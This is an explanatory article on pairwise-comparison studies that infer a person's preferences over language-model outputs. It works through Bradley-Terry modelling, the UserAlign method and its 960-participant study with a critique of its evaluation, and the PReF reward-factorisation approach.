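# Pairwise-comparison user studies for inferring personal preferences over language-model outputs

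## How a preference-inference study works

A preference-inference study estimates what a particular person likes in the output of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers present two outputs at a time, such as two answers to "What should I cook for dinner?", and ask the person to choose the one they prefer. Each such question is a pairwise comparison. The researchers estimate the person's taste from a handful of choices and use that estimate to select or generate further outputs. They then check whether the person prefers these to the ones the model would give anyone.

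Companies already use comparisons for a different purpose, which is to train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gather choices from many people, train a second model to score outputs by how well people would like them, and then train the assistant to produce outputs that score highly. The scoring model is normally a pooled-preference model, which learns from everyone's choices together and doesn't adjust for the individual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes everyone giving feedback has the same preferences.

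### One average, many people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of the people giving feedback like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful qualifications. Training on the pooled choices pushes the assistant towards directness, which suits the 40% badly. The paper adds that these losses accumulate, because someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets the wrong thing on all three.

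It is harder to say how much real people differ. Much of the data comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranks the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes in one Arena dataset, then compares each ranking with the one from everybody's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the rating formula from chess, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, explained below. The paper's conclusion that the common ranking fails most users seems too strong, because 25 votes spread over 20 models include each model only two or three times on average. Much of such a user's ranking is therefore luck, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if everyone had identical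 tastes. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 on the same votes also suggests that the individual rankings are unreliable.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) rely less on any one user's few votes by fitting a single model of choice to about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. In this model, users' tastes for things like length, tables and accuracy each vary along roughly a bell curve, and the authors estimated the width of each curve from the votes. In their simulations, the best language model for 53% of users is different from the best one for the average user. The bell curve is an assumption and the language models are old by now (Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best on average), but this is better evidence of real differences in taste than the raw rankings are.

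### Choices, descriptions and scores

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's choices with their written instructions as a way to infer their preferences, using gambles rather than texts. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 received either the choices or the instructions and predicted what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs. It got 74% right from the choices and 71% from the instructions, though the instructions did better for a quarter of participants. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so the lower accuracy seems to come from how people write instructions rather than from the written form itself.

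*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of a language-model answer mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. People who cared about a quality favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable textual signs of it, so a stated priority is a poor guide to what to change in a text. The results also give reason for caution about personalisation in general, because personal information improved the prediction of choices not used in fitting by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11.

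Participants can also score each output, say from 1 to 7, instead of comparing outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual argument for comparisons, which is that they are easier to answer and less prone to bias and inconsistency. In a comparison, the other output provides a fixed reference point, whereas a score depends on whatever standard the person has in mind. But a comparison can provide less information than a score, since one choice between two outputs carries at most one bit.

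Experiments give decent support for having people compare items rather than enter numbers, but mostly on matters of fact. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments, each with 100 crowd workers, some of whom compared items while others entered numbers. Comparing was faster in all seven and gave fewer errors in six (6% against 17% for the areas of circles). The exception was judging advertising taglines, one of the tasks closest to taste, where the error rate was 44% for comparing and 42% for entering numbers. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers, which is the very thing researchers examine in a study of personal preferences.

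*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. Its eight participants agreed on 95% of comparisons between captioned images, while their 1–5 scores correlated at only 0.65. However, many of the pairs had an obvious winner, and comparing saved no significant time. Inferring one person's taste depends on whether that person answers consistently, which agreement between people does not establish.

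Choices and scores may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers both side by side and one at a time, and the implied preferences disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. A side-by-side view may exaggerate whatever is easy to see. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding an irrelevant distracting feature flipped 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of absolute scores. The judges were language models, so it is unclear how far this applies to people. But users normally read one answer at a time, and preferences estimated from pairs could predict their reactions to single answers less well than their choices between new pairs.

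### From onboarding to evaluation

The web study by Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, follows the usual sequence closely. It opens with onboarding, in which participants read the question and learn the task and whose preferences to apply. Some choose for themselves; others play a persona, a short description of an invented person. (The word has another use: in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), onboarding means the first eight preference questions themselves.)

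The participant then makes training comparisons, choosing the better of two answers each time. Both answers come from a candidate pool, a fixed set that the model generated in advance. The pairs can be random, or a program can use active selection, which uses the participant's earlier choices to pick the pair that should be most informative to compare next. The program then estimates the participant's preferences from these choices and picks the answer in the pool that scores highest under that estimate.

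The study ends with evaluation comparisons, in which the participant sees the selected answer next to a non-personalised baseline response. Pădurean and colleagues use the model's response at zero temperature, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next word. They generate this baseline before the participant makes any choices, and participants do not know which method selected an answer.

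The win rate is the share of evaluation comparisons in which the participant prefers the personalised output to the baseline. A rate of 50% means no gain over the baseline. If participants can declare a tie, the researchers must decide how to count it. For example, Fradkin and colleagues count a tie between two Arena answers as half a win for each.

### Turning choices into weights

The estimation step needs an assumption about how taste produces choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output rises with the difference between the two outputs' scores. To get the scores, researchers describe each output by a feature vector, a list of numbers for properties such as formality and length. They describe the person by user weights, which say how much, and in which direction, each feature matters to him or her. An output's score is the sum of its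 features, each multiplied by its weight. With w for the weights and x for the feature vectors:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = w · x(A) − w · x(B)

A difference d of zero gives 50%, and a large positive d gives nearly 100%.

Pădurean and colleagues use two features in their simplest simulated test, spiciness and plant content. For example, a person with weights (2, 1) might compare dish A at (0.4, 0.1) with dish B at (0.1, 0.4). Dish A scores 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, and dish B scores 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. The difference is 0.3, for which the formula gives 0.574, so the person picks A only about 57% of the time even though the weights favor it. If the person answered the same question on three separate occasions, the chance of them picking B at least twice would be 39%.

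The dishes differ by +0.3 on spice and −0.3 on plants, so choosing A is evidence only that spice has the larger weight, not that the person likes spicy food. Testing that requires a pair that differs only in spice. Larger weights also make choices more consistent, even when the ranking stays the same. Weights of (20, 10) would rank all dishes exactly as (2, 1) does, but the weighted difference between the dishes would be 3, and the person would pick A 95% of the time. Real people are often inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators did not keep their preferences consistent among complex, high-quality answers.

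A program can estimate the weights by searching for the values that make the person's answers most probable. A Bayesian version starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and, after each answer, gives more probability to the weights that better fit that answer.

The formula also shows that pooling users' choices can favour the output they like less on average. If 60% of users have a difference of +2 in favour of A and the other 40% have −4, the average difference is −0.4, which favours B. But the majority pick A 88% of the time and the minority 2% of the time, so A takes about 54% of all the choices, and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them puts A ahead. This happens because a probability cannot go above 100%, which limits how much a strong preference can affect the choices. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) addresses the general problem that fitting one set of tastes to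 people who differ gives a biased picture even of the population's average.

### Why the training answers cannot be the test

Estimated weights tend to agree with the answers used to estimate them, whether or not they capture anything about the person. With two features and two comparisons that pose different trade-offs, every possible pair of answers, even a random one, fits some set of weights. With 64 features and ten comparisons, a perfect fit is almost guaranteed.

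A study may select an output because it won several training comparisons, so counting those wins again as evidence would be circular. Under active selection, the training pairs are also unusual, because the program chose pairs whose answers were hard to predict.

Researchers leave some answers out of the estimation step and use them to check the predictions. Depending on the study, they hold out the answers for particular pairs, questions or conversations, or all the answers from particular people. As a further precaution, Ellis and Huang kept participants unaware that their second set of choices would be used for this check, so participants had no reason to imitate their earlier answers.

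### The robot that played mini-golf

The design predates today's assistants, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from such comparisons to two papers from 2011. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) explain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that roboticists adopted it because people cannot reliably put a number on how well a robot moved, and often cannot demonstrate the movement either. They use the model of the person described above, with linear weights on features and the same formula for the choice.

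In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm a variant of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each participant gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9, which the robot did not have, and then answered 50 comparisons between two shots. The researchers used a separate 15 comparisons to train each of three methods and five random ones as a held-out test set. They shuffled all 50 so that no method benefited from coming early or late.

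Two of the methods used active selection. One of these had linear weights, and the other a Gaussian process, a flexible model in which the score can rise and fall anywhere across the range of shots. The third method combined a Gaussian process with random questions. (For the choice probabilities the researchers used the probit curve, which has much the same shape as the Bradley-Terry one.)

The active Gaussian process predicted 74% of the held-out choices, while the Gaussian process with random questions and the linear method each predicted 62%. The robot then played the shot that each method scored highest, and participants rated it from 1 to 9. The average ratings were 6.9 for the active Gaussian process, 5.1 for the one with random questions and 3.4 for the linear method. A linear score always peaks at the edge of the possible range, so the linear method could not choose a favourite target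 in the middle. User weights on text have the same limit. If length has a positive weight, the longest answer always scores highest, and the model cannot represent a preference for medium length unless the researchers add a feature for it.

The study was small. Each participant answered five test questions, for a total of 50 answers, so one answer changes a participant's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The participants had also just written down their scores for the targets, which probably made their preferences clearer than most people's preferences about prose.

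### Predicting a choice and winning one

Bıyık and colleagues ran two tests, and later studies often report only one. In a prediction test, the researchers take a pair the person has already judged and check whether the estimate predicts their choice. This test is easy to run because it works on old data and needs no new outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but even a perfect estimate would usually score below 100%. On the two dishes above, someone who knew the weights exactly would be right 57% of the time, so a prediction accuracy means little without some idea of how closely matched the options in each pair were.

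In a win-rate test, the person compares a newly selected or generated output with a baseline. Pădurean and colleagues did this with answers from a pool. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants judged whole models without knowing which were personalised. This kind of test is closer to what a user would experience, but its result depends on the estimate and also on whether the pool contains anything the person likes and how good the baseline is. An estimate that ranks the middling outputs wrongly can still rank the best one first. The two tests can disagree, as they did for the two golf methods that tied at 62%.

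Some published win rates don't come from users comparing the two options directly. Fradkin and colleagues report that a system that picks among ten models' answers, based on the question and the user's tastes, has a 65% win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They calculated this rate from their fitted model of users' choices. No user compared the selected answers with the baseline, so any error in the fitted tastes affects both which answers the system picks and its calculated win rate.

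## UserAlign: finding one person's best answer to one question

UserAlign, which Pădurean and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, aims only to find the answer in a candidate pool that one person likes best. It starts from scratch for each question, so it doesn't need accurate user weights, only weights that rank the right answer first. Pădurean and colleagues hoped that ten or twenty comparisons would therefore be enough, where earlier methods often need many more. They tested UserAlign with 960 people, who compared the selected outputs with a baseline.

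### How the program picks the next pair

The pool consists of 20 answers from GPT-4o for text, or 40 images from GPT-Image-1 for pictures. For half of the pool, the model is given only the plain question. For the other half, it first lists interests that someone asking the question might have, then produces one answer for each interest. The second half adds variety. In one pool printed in the paper, for "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", nine of the ten plain answers are chicken dishes, two of them word-for-word identical. The other ten answers include a chickpea curry, a ribeye steak and a tofu stir-fry.

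A separate model then turns each output into a feature vector, with 64 numbers for a text and 512 for an image. These vectors, called embeddings, place similar outputs close together, but the individual numbers don't represent named qualities such as "spiciness". So the user weights only serve to rank the pool, and nobody could learn a person's taste by reading them.

Every round begins with an estimate. The program fits Bradley-Terry weights to the person's choices so far, within a limit on their overall size. The answer that scores highest with these fitted weights is the current best. Other weights may explain the choices nearly as well, though, so the program also keeps a set of all the weights it still considers possible. For every other answer y in the pool, it searches this set for the weights w that are most favourable to y, and calculates how far y would then lead the current best,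 b:

lead = w · x(y) − w · x(b)

The answer with the largest possible lead over the current best becomes the challenger, and the person sees the two side by side. Suppose dish A from the earlier example is the current best, and the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) are still possible. Dish B trails A by 0.3 under the first and leads by 0.3 under the second, so B's largest possible lead is 0.3.

The program stops and returns the current best answer if no other answer in the pool could be better by more than a tolerance, ε. Otherwise the person chooses, the program removes the weights that don't fit that choice, and the next round begins. With a tolerance of zero, the program continues until no other answer scores higher under any of the remaining weights. The calculation takes about 0.13 seconds per round for text and 0.87 seconds for images, fast enough for live use. Generating the pool cost the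 authors about one cent per question for text and $1.71 for images.

UserAlign's questions only cover answers that might replace the current best, and they reveal little about how the person would rank the others. Learning the person's general taste would require different questions.

### Two ways of ruling out weights

The number of comparisons depends on how quickly the set of possible weights shrinks. Pădurean and colleagues describe a cautious version and a fast one. The cautious version measures how badly any given weights fit the person's choices. Its measure is the loss: for each choice, take the probability that the weights gave to what the person actually picked, take the negative logarithm, and add these up. Weights stay in the set as long as

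loss(w) ≤ loss(fitted weights) + β

where β is an allowance for answers that went the unlikely way. The formula for β makes the allowance wide enough that the person's true weights stay in the set for the whole session with at least 95% probability, provided that the person really chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes. It follows that the answer the program returns is within ε of the best in the pool, with the same probability.

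The person with weights (2, 1) prefers dish A but picks dish B 43% of the time. When that happens, the true weights have a loss of 0.85, and the best-fitting weights allowed have a loss of 0.25. The gap of 0.6 is far below the allowance of about 45 after one comparison, so the true weights are not ruled out.

Such a wide allowance makes the cautious version almost useless in a short session. With 64 features, the published formula gives an allowance of about 665 after one comparison and 1,059 after 199. Each choice can add at most 3.05 to the loss, so 199 choices can add at most 607, which is too little for the program to rule out any weights. The challenger is then always the answer farthest from the current best in the embedding, so the person's choices affect the challenger only by changing which answer is the current best.

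The authors' simulations fit this. On dinner questions with a tolerance of 0.5 or less, the cautious version always used all 199 allowed comparisons, and its chosen answer beat the baseline 85% of the time. Fitting weights to 199 randomly chosen pairs produced an answer that beat the baseline 93% of the time. The authors also prove an upper bound on how many comparisons the cautious version can need, but for 20 answers, which form only 190 different pairs, and a tolerance of 0.5, this bound is more than a billion.

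The fast version, which is UserAlign proper, also treats every choice as free of error and discards all weights that would have favoured the rejected option. Dish A's score minus dish B's is 0.3 × (spice weight − plant weight), so if the person picks A, the program discards all weights that put more on plants than on spice. If the person picks B, it discards all weights that put more on spice, including the true ones, and no later answer can bring them back. This person would pick B over A 43% of the time.

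The damage can extend beyond these two dishes. Suppose the pool also contains dish C, which is spicier and less plant-based, at (0.8, −0.3). Its true score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, compared with 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so it is this person's favourite. C and B differ by 0.7 × (spice weight − plant weight). Once the person has picked B over A, no surviving weights put C above B, and C cannot challenge B even though the person would choose it two times out of three. (With A as the current best, UserAlign would have tried C before B, because C has the larger possible lead. But the person would pick A over C 40% of the time, with the same result.)

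The method is a little less brittle than this suggests, because the current best comes from the fitted weights, which the error-free rule doesn't restrict. If later answers favoured spice strongly enough, the fitted weights could still move back and make C the current best.

### Do people answer without error?

The UserAlign paper defends the assumption in a footnote, on the grounds that the work focuses on short sessions on a specific task, in which users typically have clear and stable preferences.

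The part about stability is plausible, since someone who wants a mild dinner tonight will probably still want one in seven minutes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot when a researcher asks for one, which is a problem for inferring preferences from choices. But they accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract question, and that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgments where one output is clearly better. It is less clear that dinner suggestions from a single model meet that condition, because most of them are good.

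Stable preferences also don't guarantee error-free answers. The person in the dish example never changes their weights but still picks the lower-scoring dish 43% of the time. The footnote gives reasons to assume that a person's taste stays the same during the session, but the rule depends on the stronger assumption that every choice reflects that taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their choices. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers a second time. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 had written the answers to questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. The participants preferred the same answer as before in 68% of the pairs. They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

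If errors are independent and equally likely on both occasions, 68% agreement means that each choice has an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A session of ten such choices would be free of mistakes only 11% of the time. UserAlign's participants probably did better, because three days is much longer than one session and people in the repeat test could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to agree. The difference between strong and slight preferences is still a problem for the error-free rule, because UserAlign records only which option the person picked and discards the same weights whether the choice was hesitant or emphatic.

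The way UserAlign picks challengers gives it some protection, since an answer with a large possible lead usually lies far from the current best. The program will seldom ask anyone to choose between two nearly identical chicken dishes. UserAlign also did better than learning from random pairs when simulated users made exactly the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, on a version of the dinner task with just two features. In that setting at least, the speed gained from the harsh rule outweighed the harm from sometimes discarding the true weights. This result supports the rule better than the choice of challengers does, although it is hard to know how far it carries over to 64 features.

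If the person's choices contradict each other, there may be no weights that agree with all of them. UserAlign then uses only the fitted weights. The current best has the highest score under those weights by definition, so no challenger can have a positive lead, and the stopping rule ends the session. When the researchers fix the number of comparisons in advance, the program instead draws random challengers once no viable one remains.

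This fallback can detect a mistake only if it completes a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. With 64 features and only 20 answers, some set of weights will produce practically any ranking of the pool, so the program treats any other mistake as an unusual taste.

### Tests on simulated users

Before the human study, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It received a short persona, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic platform games and likes heroes with some retro charm, and chose the output that this person would prefer. On dinner questions with a tolerance of 0.5, UserAlign used 11.4 comparisons on average, and its selected answer beat the baseline every time. Learning from ten random pairs produced an answer that beat the baseline 89% of the time. On 100 questions from an existing dataset, with a tolerance of zero, UserAlign's win rate was 96% after about 21 comparisons,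 compared with 82% for random pairs after 20. For images, UserAlign reached 95% after 49 comparisons, and random pairs reached 84% after 50.

The simulated users were GPT-4o-mini run at zero temperature, so they answered a repeated question nearly the same way each time. This makes them close to the error-free user the rule assumes. They therefore suit the method, and its large advantage over random pairs is unsurprising.

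At zero tolerance, UserAlign needs at least as many comparisons on average as a simple knockout contest, which uses no feature vectors. In a knockout, the winner of each comparison meets a new opponent, so finding the best of 20 answers takes 19 comparisons if the person never makes a mistake. UserAlign averaged between 19.1 and 21.1 comparisons in the three text tasks with 64 features, and 49.3 for the pool of 40 images, where a knockout would take 39. When some set of weights fits practically any ranking, the program can't rule out an answer until it has lost a comparison. Each comparison has one loser, so ruling out 19 answers takes at least 19 comparisons.

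The feature vectors can still help earlier on, in choosing which unseen answers to try first. The best evidence is a simulation with a pool of 1,000 dinner suggestions. After 20 comparisons the simulated user could have seen at most 40 of them, yet UserAlign's selection beat the baseline 97% of the time, compared with 83% for random pairs and 52% for an answer drawn at random.

### The study with 960 participants

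Pădurean and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and divided them into eight groups of 120. Half of the participants compared dinner suggestions, and half compared pictures, such as concept art for a video-game hero. Half played a persona, and half chose for themselves. UserAlign chose the pairs for half of the participants, and the other half used a baseline that this section calls random-pair learning. It shows random pairs from the same pool, fits Bradley-Terry weights to the choices and selects the answer with the highest score.

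On the opening page, participants read that the system aimed to provide personalised content and would infer preferences from pairwise comparisons. During onboarding, they then read one question, which the researchers had assigned them from a list of ten. Those in the persona condition also read their persona, and the others read an instruction to reflect on how they would like the question answered.

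In the second stage, titled "Pairwise Comparisons for Training", participants made ten comparisons for text or twenty for images. Each time, they had to choose one of two options, whichever better fitted the persona or their own preferences.

In the final stage, "Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluation", each participant made three more choices under the same instruction. Each choice paired the baseline response, which GPT-4o or GPT-Image-1 had generated at zero temperature, with the method's selection after all the training comparisons, its selection halfway through them, or a random answer from the pool. A session lasted about seven and a half minutes and paid $1.80, or about $14.40 an hour.

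The table gives win rates against the baseline in per cent, with standard errors in brackets. The figures for random selection combine the participants of both methods and are the same in both rows of a condition because a random draw doesn't depend on the training comparisons.

| Task and condition | Training comparisons | UserAlign | Random-pair learning | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
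| Text, persona | 5 | 82.5 (3.5) | 71.7 (4.1) | 44.2 (3.2) |
| Text, persona | 10 | 89.2 (2.8) | 78.3 (3.8) | 44.2 (3.2) |
| Text, own preferences | 5 | 79.2 (3.7) | 73.3 (4.0) | 43.8 (3.2) |
| Text, own preferences | 10 | 85.8 (3.2) | 76.7 (3.9) | 43.8 (3.2) |
| Images, persona | 10 | 81.7 (3.5) | 75.6 (3.9) | 46.9 (3.2) |
| Images, persona | 20 | 90.0 (2.7) | 81.5 (3.6) | 46.9 (3.2) |
| Images, own preferences | 10 | 79.8 (3.7) | 78.3 (3.8) | 42.3 (3.2) |
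| Images, own preferences | 20 | 82.4 (3.5) | 79.2 (3.7) | 42.3 (3.2) |

A randomly drawn output loses to the baseline slightly more often than it wins. Both methods that use the participant's choices do far better, winning more than 70% of the time after only five comparisons on dinner suggestions. The difference from random selection is many times the standard error in every case, so the comparisons almost certainly helped.

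It is less clear how much UserAlign's way of choosing pairs adds. Among people choosing dinner suggestions for themselves, 103 of 120 (85.8%) preferred UserAlign's selection to the baseline at the full budget. In a separate group, 92 of 120 (76.7%) preferred the selection from random pairs to the baseline. The gap is 9.1 percentage points. Because the groups consist of different people, its standard error is the square root of 3.2² + 3.9², or 5.0 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 19 points. For images, the gap is 3.2 points with a standard error of 5.1, which is compatible with no advantage.

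The paper describes UserAlign as consistently outperforming the other method, and it had the higher win rate in all eight rows. Averaged over the four conditions at the full budget, its advantage is 8 points with a standard error of 2.4, so it is probably real. But much of it comes from the persona conditions, where the gaps are 10.9 and 8.5 points. For participants choosing for themselves, the average advantage is 6 points with a standard error of 3.6. These standard errors also treat the sessions as unrelated, although each group of 120 shared ten questions and their pools. The brackets in the table therefore understate the uncertainty about how the methods would compare on ten other questions.

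### Playing a persona

A persona gives the participant a standard to apply. If the card describes a vegan who avoids spicy food, the participant can easily reject steak, and two participants with the same card will mostly agree. This makes the answers more consistent, which the error-free rule depends on. UserAlign's win rates at the full budget were higher with personas, by 3 points for text and 8 for images, though neither difference is large relative to its standard error (about 4 points for both). Random-pair learning, which tolerates errors, showed no such pattern, and at half the budget it did slightly better for people who chose for themselves.

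The persona condition tests whether the program can recover a description written by the researchers through a participant's interpretation of it. This is a reasonable check that the method works, since the researchers know roughly what the right answer looks like. But the results show little about the participant's own taste, and a user who had such a description could paste it into the prompt. The results for people's own preferences are the ones that matter for personalisation, and UserAlign's advantage is least certain there.

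Even there, the preferences concerned a question that the participant hadn't asked. Someone doing paid tasks in the morning may have no particular wishes about dinner until they see the first pair. The instruction to reflect on preferences beforehand may have helped. Someone actually planning a meal might answer more consistently, or might reject the whole pool.

### Testing on the same question

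In the evaluation comparisons, only the pair is new. The participant has not yet compared the selected output with the baseline, but the question is the same as in the training stage, and the selected output comes from the pool that the participant has just been judging. This is fair for UserAlign's stated purpose, which is only to find a good answer to the question at hand, and the authors list the separate treatment of each question as a limitation. A high win rate is therefore no evidence that the program has learned anything about the person that would carry over to another question.

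A rough calculation shows how high a win rate is possible without learning any weights. Suppose a program repeatedly compares the participant's last choice with a random new answer. After ten comparisons, a participant who never makes a mistake is left with their favourite of 11 answers. If the baseline answer is typical of the pool, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 12, so the favourite beats it with a probability of 11/12, or 92%. After five comparisons, the probability is 6/7, or 86%. With human participants, UserAlign's win rate on text was between 86% and 89% after ten comparisons, and between 79% and 83% after five.

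This simple program would score below 92% in practice, because real people make mistakes and the baseline was somewhat better than a typical answer. The study didn't include anything like it, so the human results can't show whether the embedding and the weights contributed much, or whether most of the gain came from letting people see several options and keeping the one they liked.

### Has the participant already chosen the winner?

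Reusing the question creates another difficulty because, by the evaluation stage, a participant will usually have seen and chosen the selected answer several times. UserAlign keeps its current best answer on the screen while the challengers change, and the paper describes that answer as an incumbent facing continual challenges. The baseline was not among the training options, although some of the plain answers in the pool may resemble it.

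This familiarity may have raised the win rates, although this is an inference from the design that the study did not test. Participants may come to like an answer more because they have chosen it, or they may just recognise it. The opening page describes a system that infers preferences, and a heading announces the evaluation, so participants might naturally pick the answer they had been picking before.

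Psychologists have studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. People choose what they already like, so a higher rating afterwards may just reflect the old preference. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all designed to remove this problem. They found that choosing did raise later liking, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), which psychologists would call a small to medium effect.

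Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no such effect in an experiment structured more like UserAlign's final stage. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly worse or plainly better. The alternative was assigned at random, and it determined whether they chose or rejected the target. They then chose between the target and a lottery they hadn't seen before, for real money. The analysis covered 586 people, who each made eight of these later choices. Those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them, 6.02 times.

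This experiment was large and careful, but its first choices required no thought because one lottery was always obviously better. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that choices involving a real trade-off may work differently, and most of UserAlign's training comparisons involve such trade-offs. People also have less reason to change their minds about a lottery, whose prizes and probabilities are fully specified, than about a picture of a video-game hero. Enisman and colleagues' estimate seems more relevant to outputs like these, though it can't be converted directly into points of win rate.

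Familiarity would also affect the two methods unequally. With ten random pairs from a pool of 20, any given answer has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of appearing at least once. The chance is higher for the answer that random-pair learning selects, because the fitted weights tend to give higher scores to answers that won. But the user won't have seen that answer round after round, as they do with UserAlign's incumbent. Part of the 9-point gap on dinner suggestions could therefore come from repetition.

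Familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole result. In the sessions with random pairs, participants had also seen the randomly selected answer about 65% of the time, and random selection still lost to the baseline more often than it won. Merely having been seen can't help an answer much, although having been chosen repeatedly might. The simulated users, who presumably judged each pair afresh, also favoured UserAlign's selections by a wide margin. The 42-point difference between UserAlign and random selection for people's own dinner preferences is too large for recognition alone to explain, but the difference between the two learning methods is small enough that recognition could account for much of it. Testing on new questions, as the PReF study does, avoids the problem because participants haven't seen any of the answers.

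### What the selected answer competed against

Comparing the selected answer with the baseline doesn't show whether it suits this participant in particular. Nearly everyone would probably prefer some answers in a pool to the baseline, perhaps because they are more specific or more appetising, and any method based on participants' choices will tend to find them. The researchers could have checked this by showing each participant an answer the program selected for someone else with the same question. If that answer had also beaten the baseline 80% of the time, the gain would have little to do with personal taste.

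The human participants compared UserAlign's selection and the one from random pairs with the same baseline, not directly with each other, so the only evidence from people is how often each selection beat that baseline. Simulated users did compare the two directly. They preferred UserAlign's selection after zero-tolerance sessions to the one from random-pair learning with 20 comparisons in 85% to 97% of cases.

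The other obvious alternative to UserAlign is to show the user the whole pool and ask for the best answer. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical as the pool grows, which is clearly true for 1,000 answers, or for 40 long ones. But the dinner suggestions in the human study came in pools of 20, and the examples in the paper are mostly one sentence each. Reading all 20 would take a minute or two, and ten pairwise comparisons already involve reading 20 options, counting repeats.

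## PReF: fifteen comparisons to learn and fifteen to test

UserAlign starts over with each question, so ten comparisons used to find someone a good dinner suggestion don't help when the same person asks for a cover letter. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that estimates how much a person likes qualities such as brevity or informality and applies those estimates to new questions. Shenfeld presented the work in July 2025 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Most of the results come from simulated users, but the paper also includes a study with 28 people.

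### Shared base functions, personal weights

In this field, a reward is the score an answer gets under a model of someone's taste. PReF assumes that everybody's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base functions. A base function takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which might reflect how concise the answer is. With φ for the base functions and λ for the user weights:

reward = λ₁ × φ₁(question, answer) + λ₂ × φ₂(question, answer) + …

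PReF uses the base functions' scores as the feature vector in the Bradley-Terry model. It learns these six or eight features from many people's choices, so they should reflect how those people's tastes differ. UserAlign instead takes its 64 features from a general-purpose embedding.

The authors' project page contrasts a business professional, who may prefer concise and formal answers, with a student who values detailed explanations. Suppose that the only two base functions are conciseness and formality. Answer A scores 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. With some invented weights, the two people's rewards are:

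| Person | Weights (conciseness, formality) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3, 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Student | −2, 1 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 15% |

Adding a third person would mean estimating two new numbers rather than training a new model, and a handful of that person's choices can give a rough estimate. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model on one simulated user's choices, it needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

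### Learning the base functions

To find the base functions, the researchers need a dataset in which many people judge the same pairs. They put the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair, entering 1 if the person chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. If the assumption is right, two much smaller tables can explain the large one. One holds each person's weights, and the other holds the difference between the two answers in each pair on each base function. Recovering the small tables from the large one is called matrix factorisation.

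The table behind the human study covers 84 simulated users and 100 pairs, or 8,400 choices in all. With eight base functions, the small tables hold 672 weights and 800 differences, 1,472 numbers altogether. (The researchers kept a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs out of training, to test on.)

The weights and the base scores multiply each other, so the best value of one depends on the other, and a fitting search from a random start can settle on a poor solution. For example, if all the weights and scores were zero, changing only the weights or only the scores would leave every reward at zero, so a gradient-based search starting there would never move.

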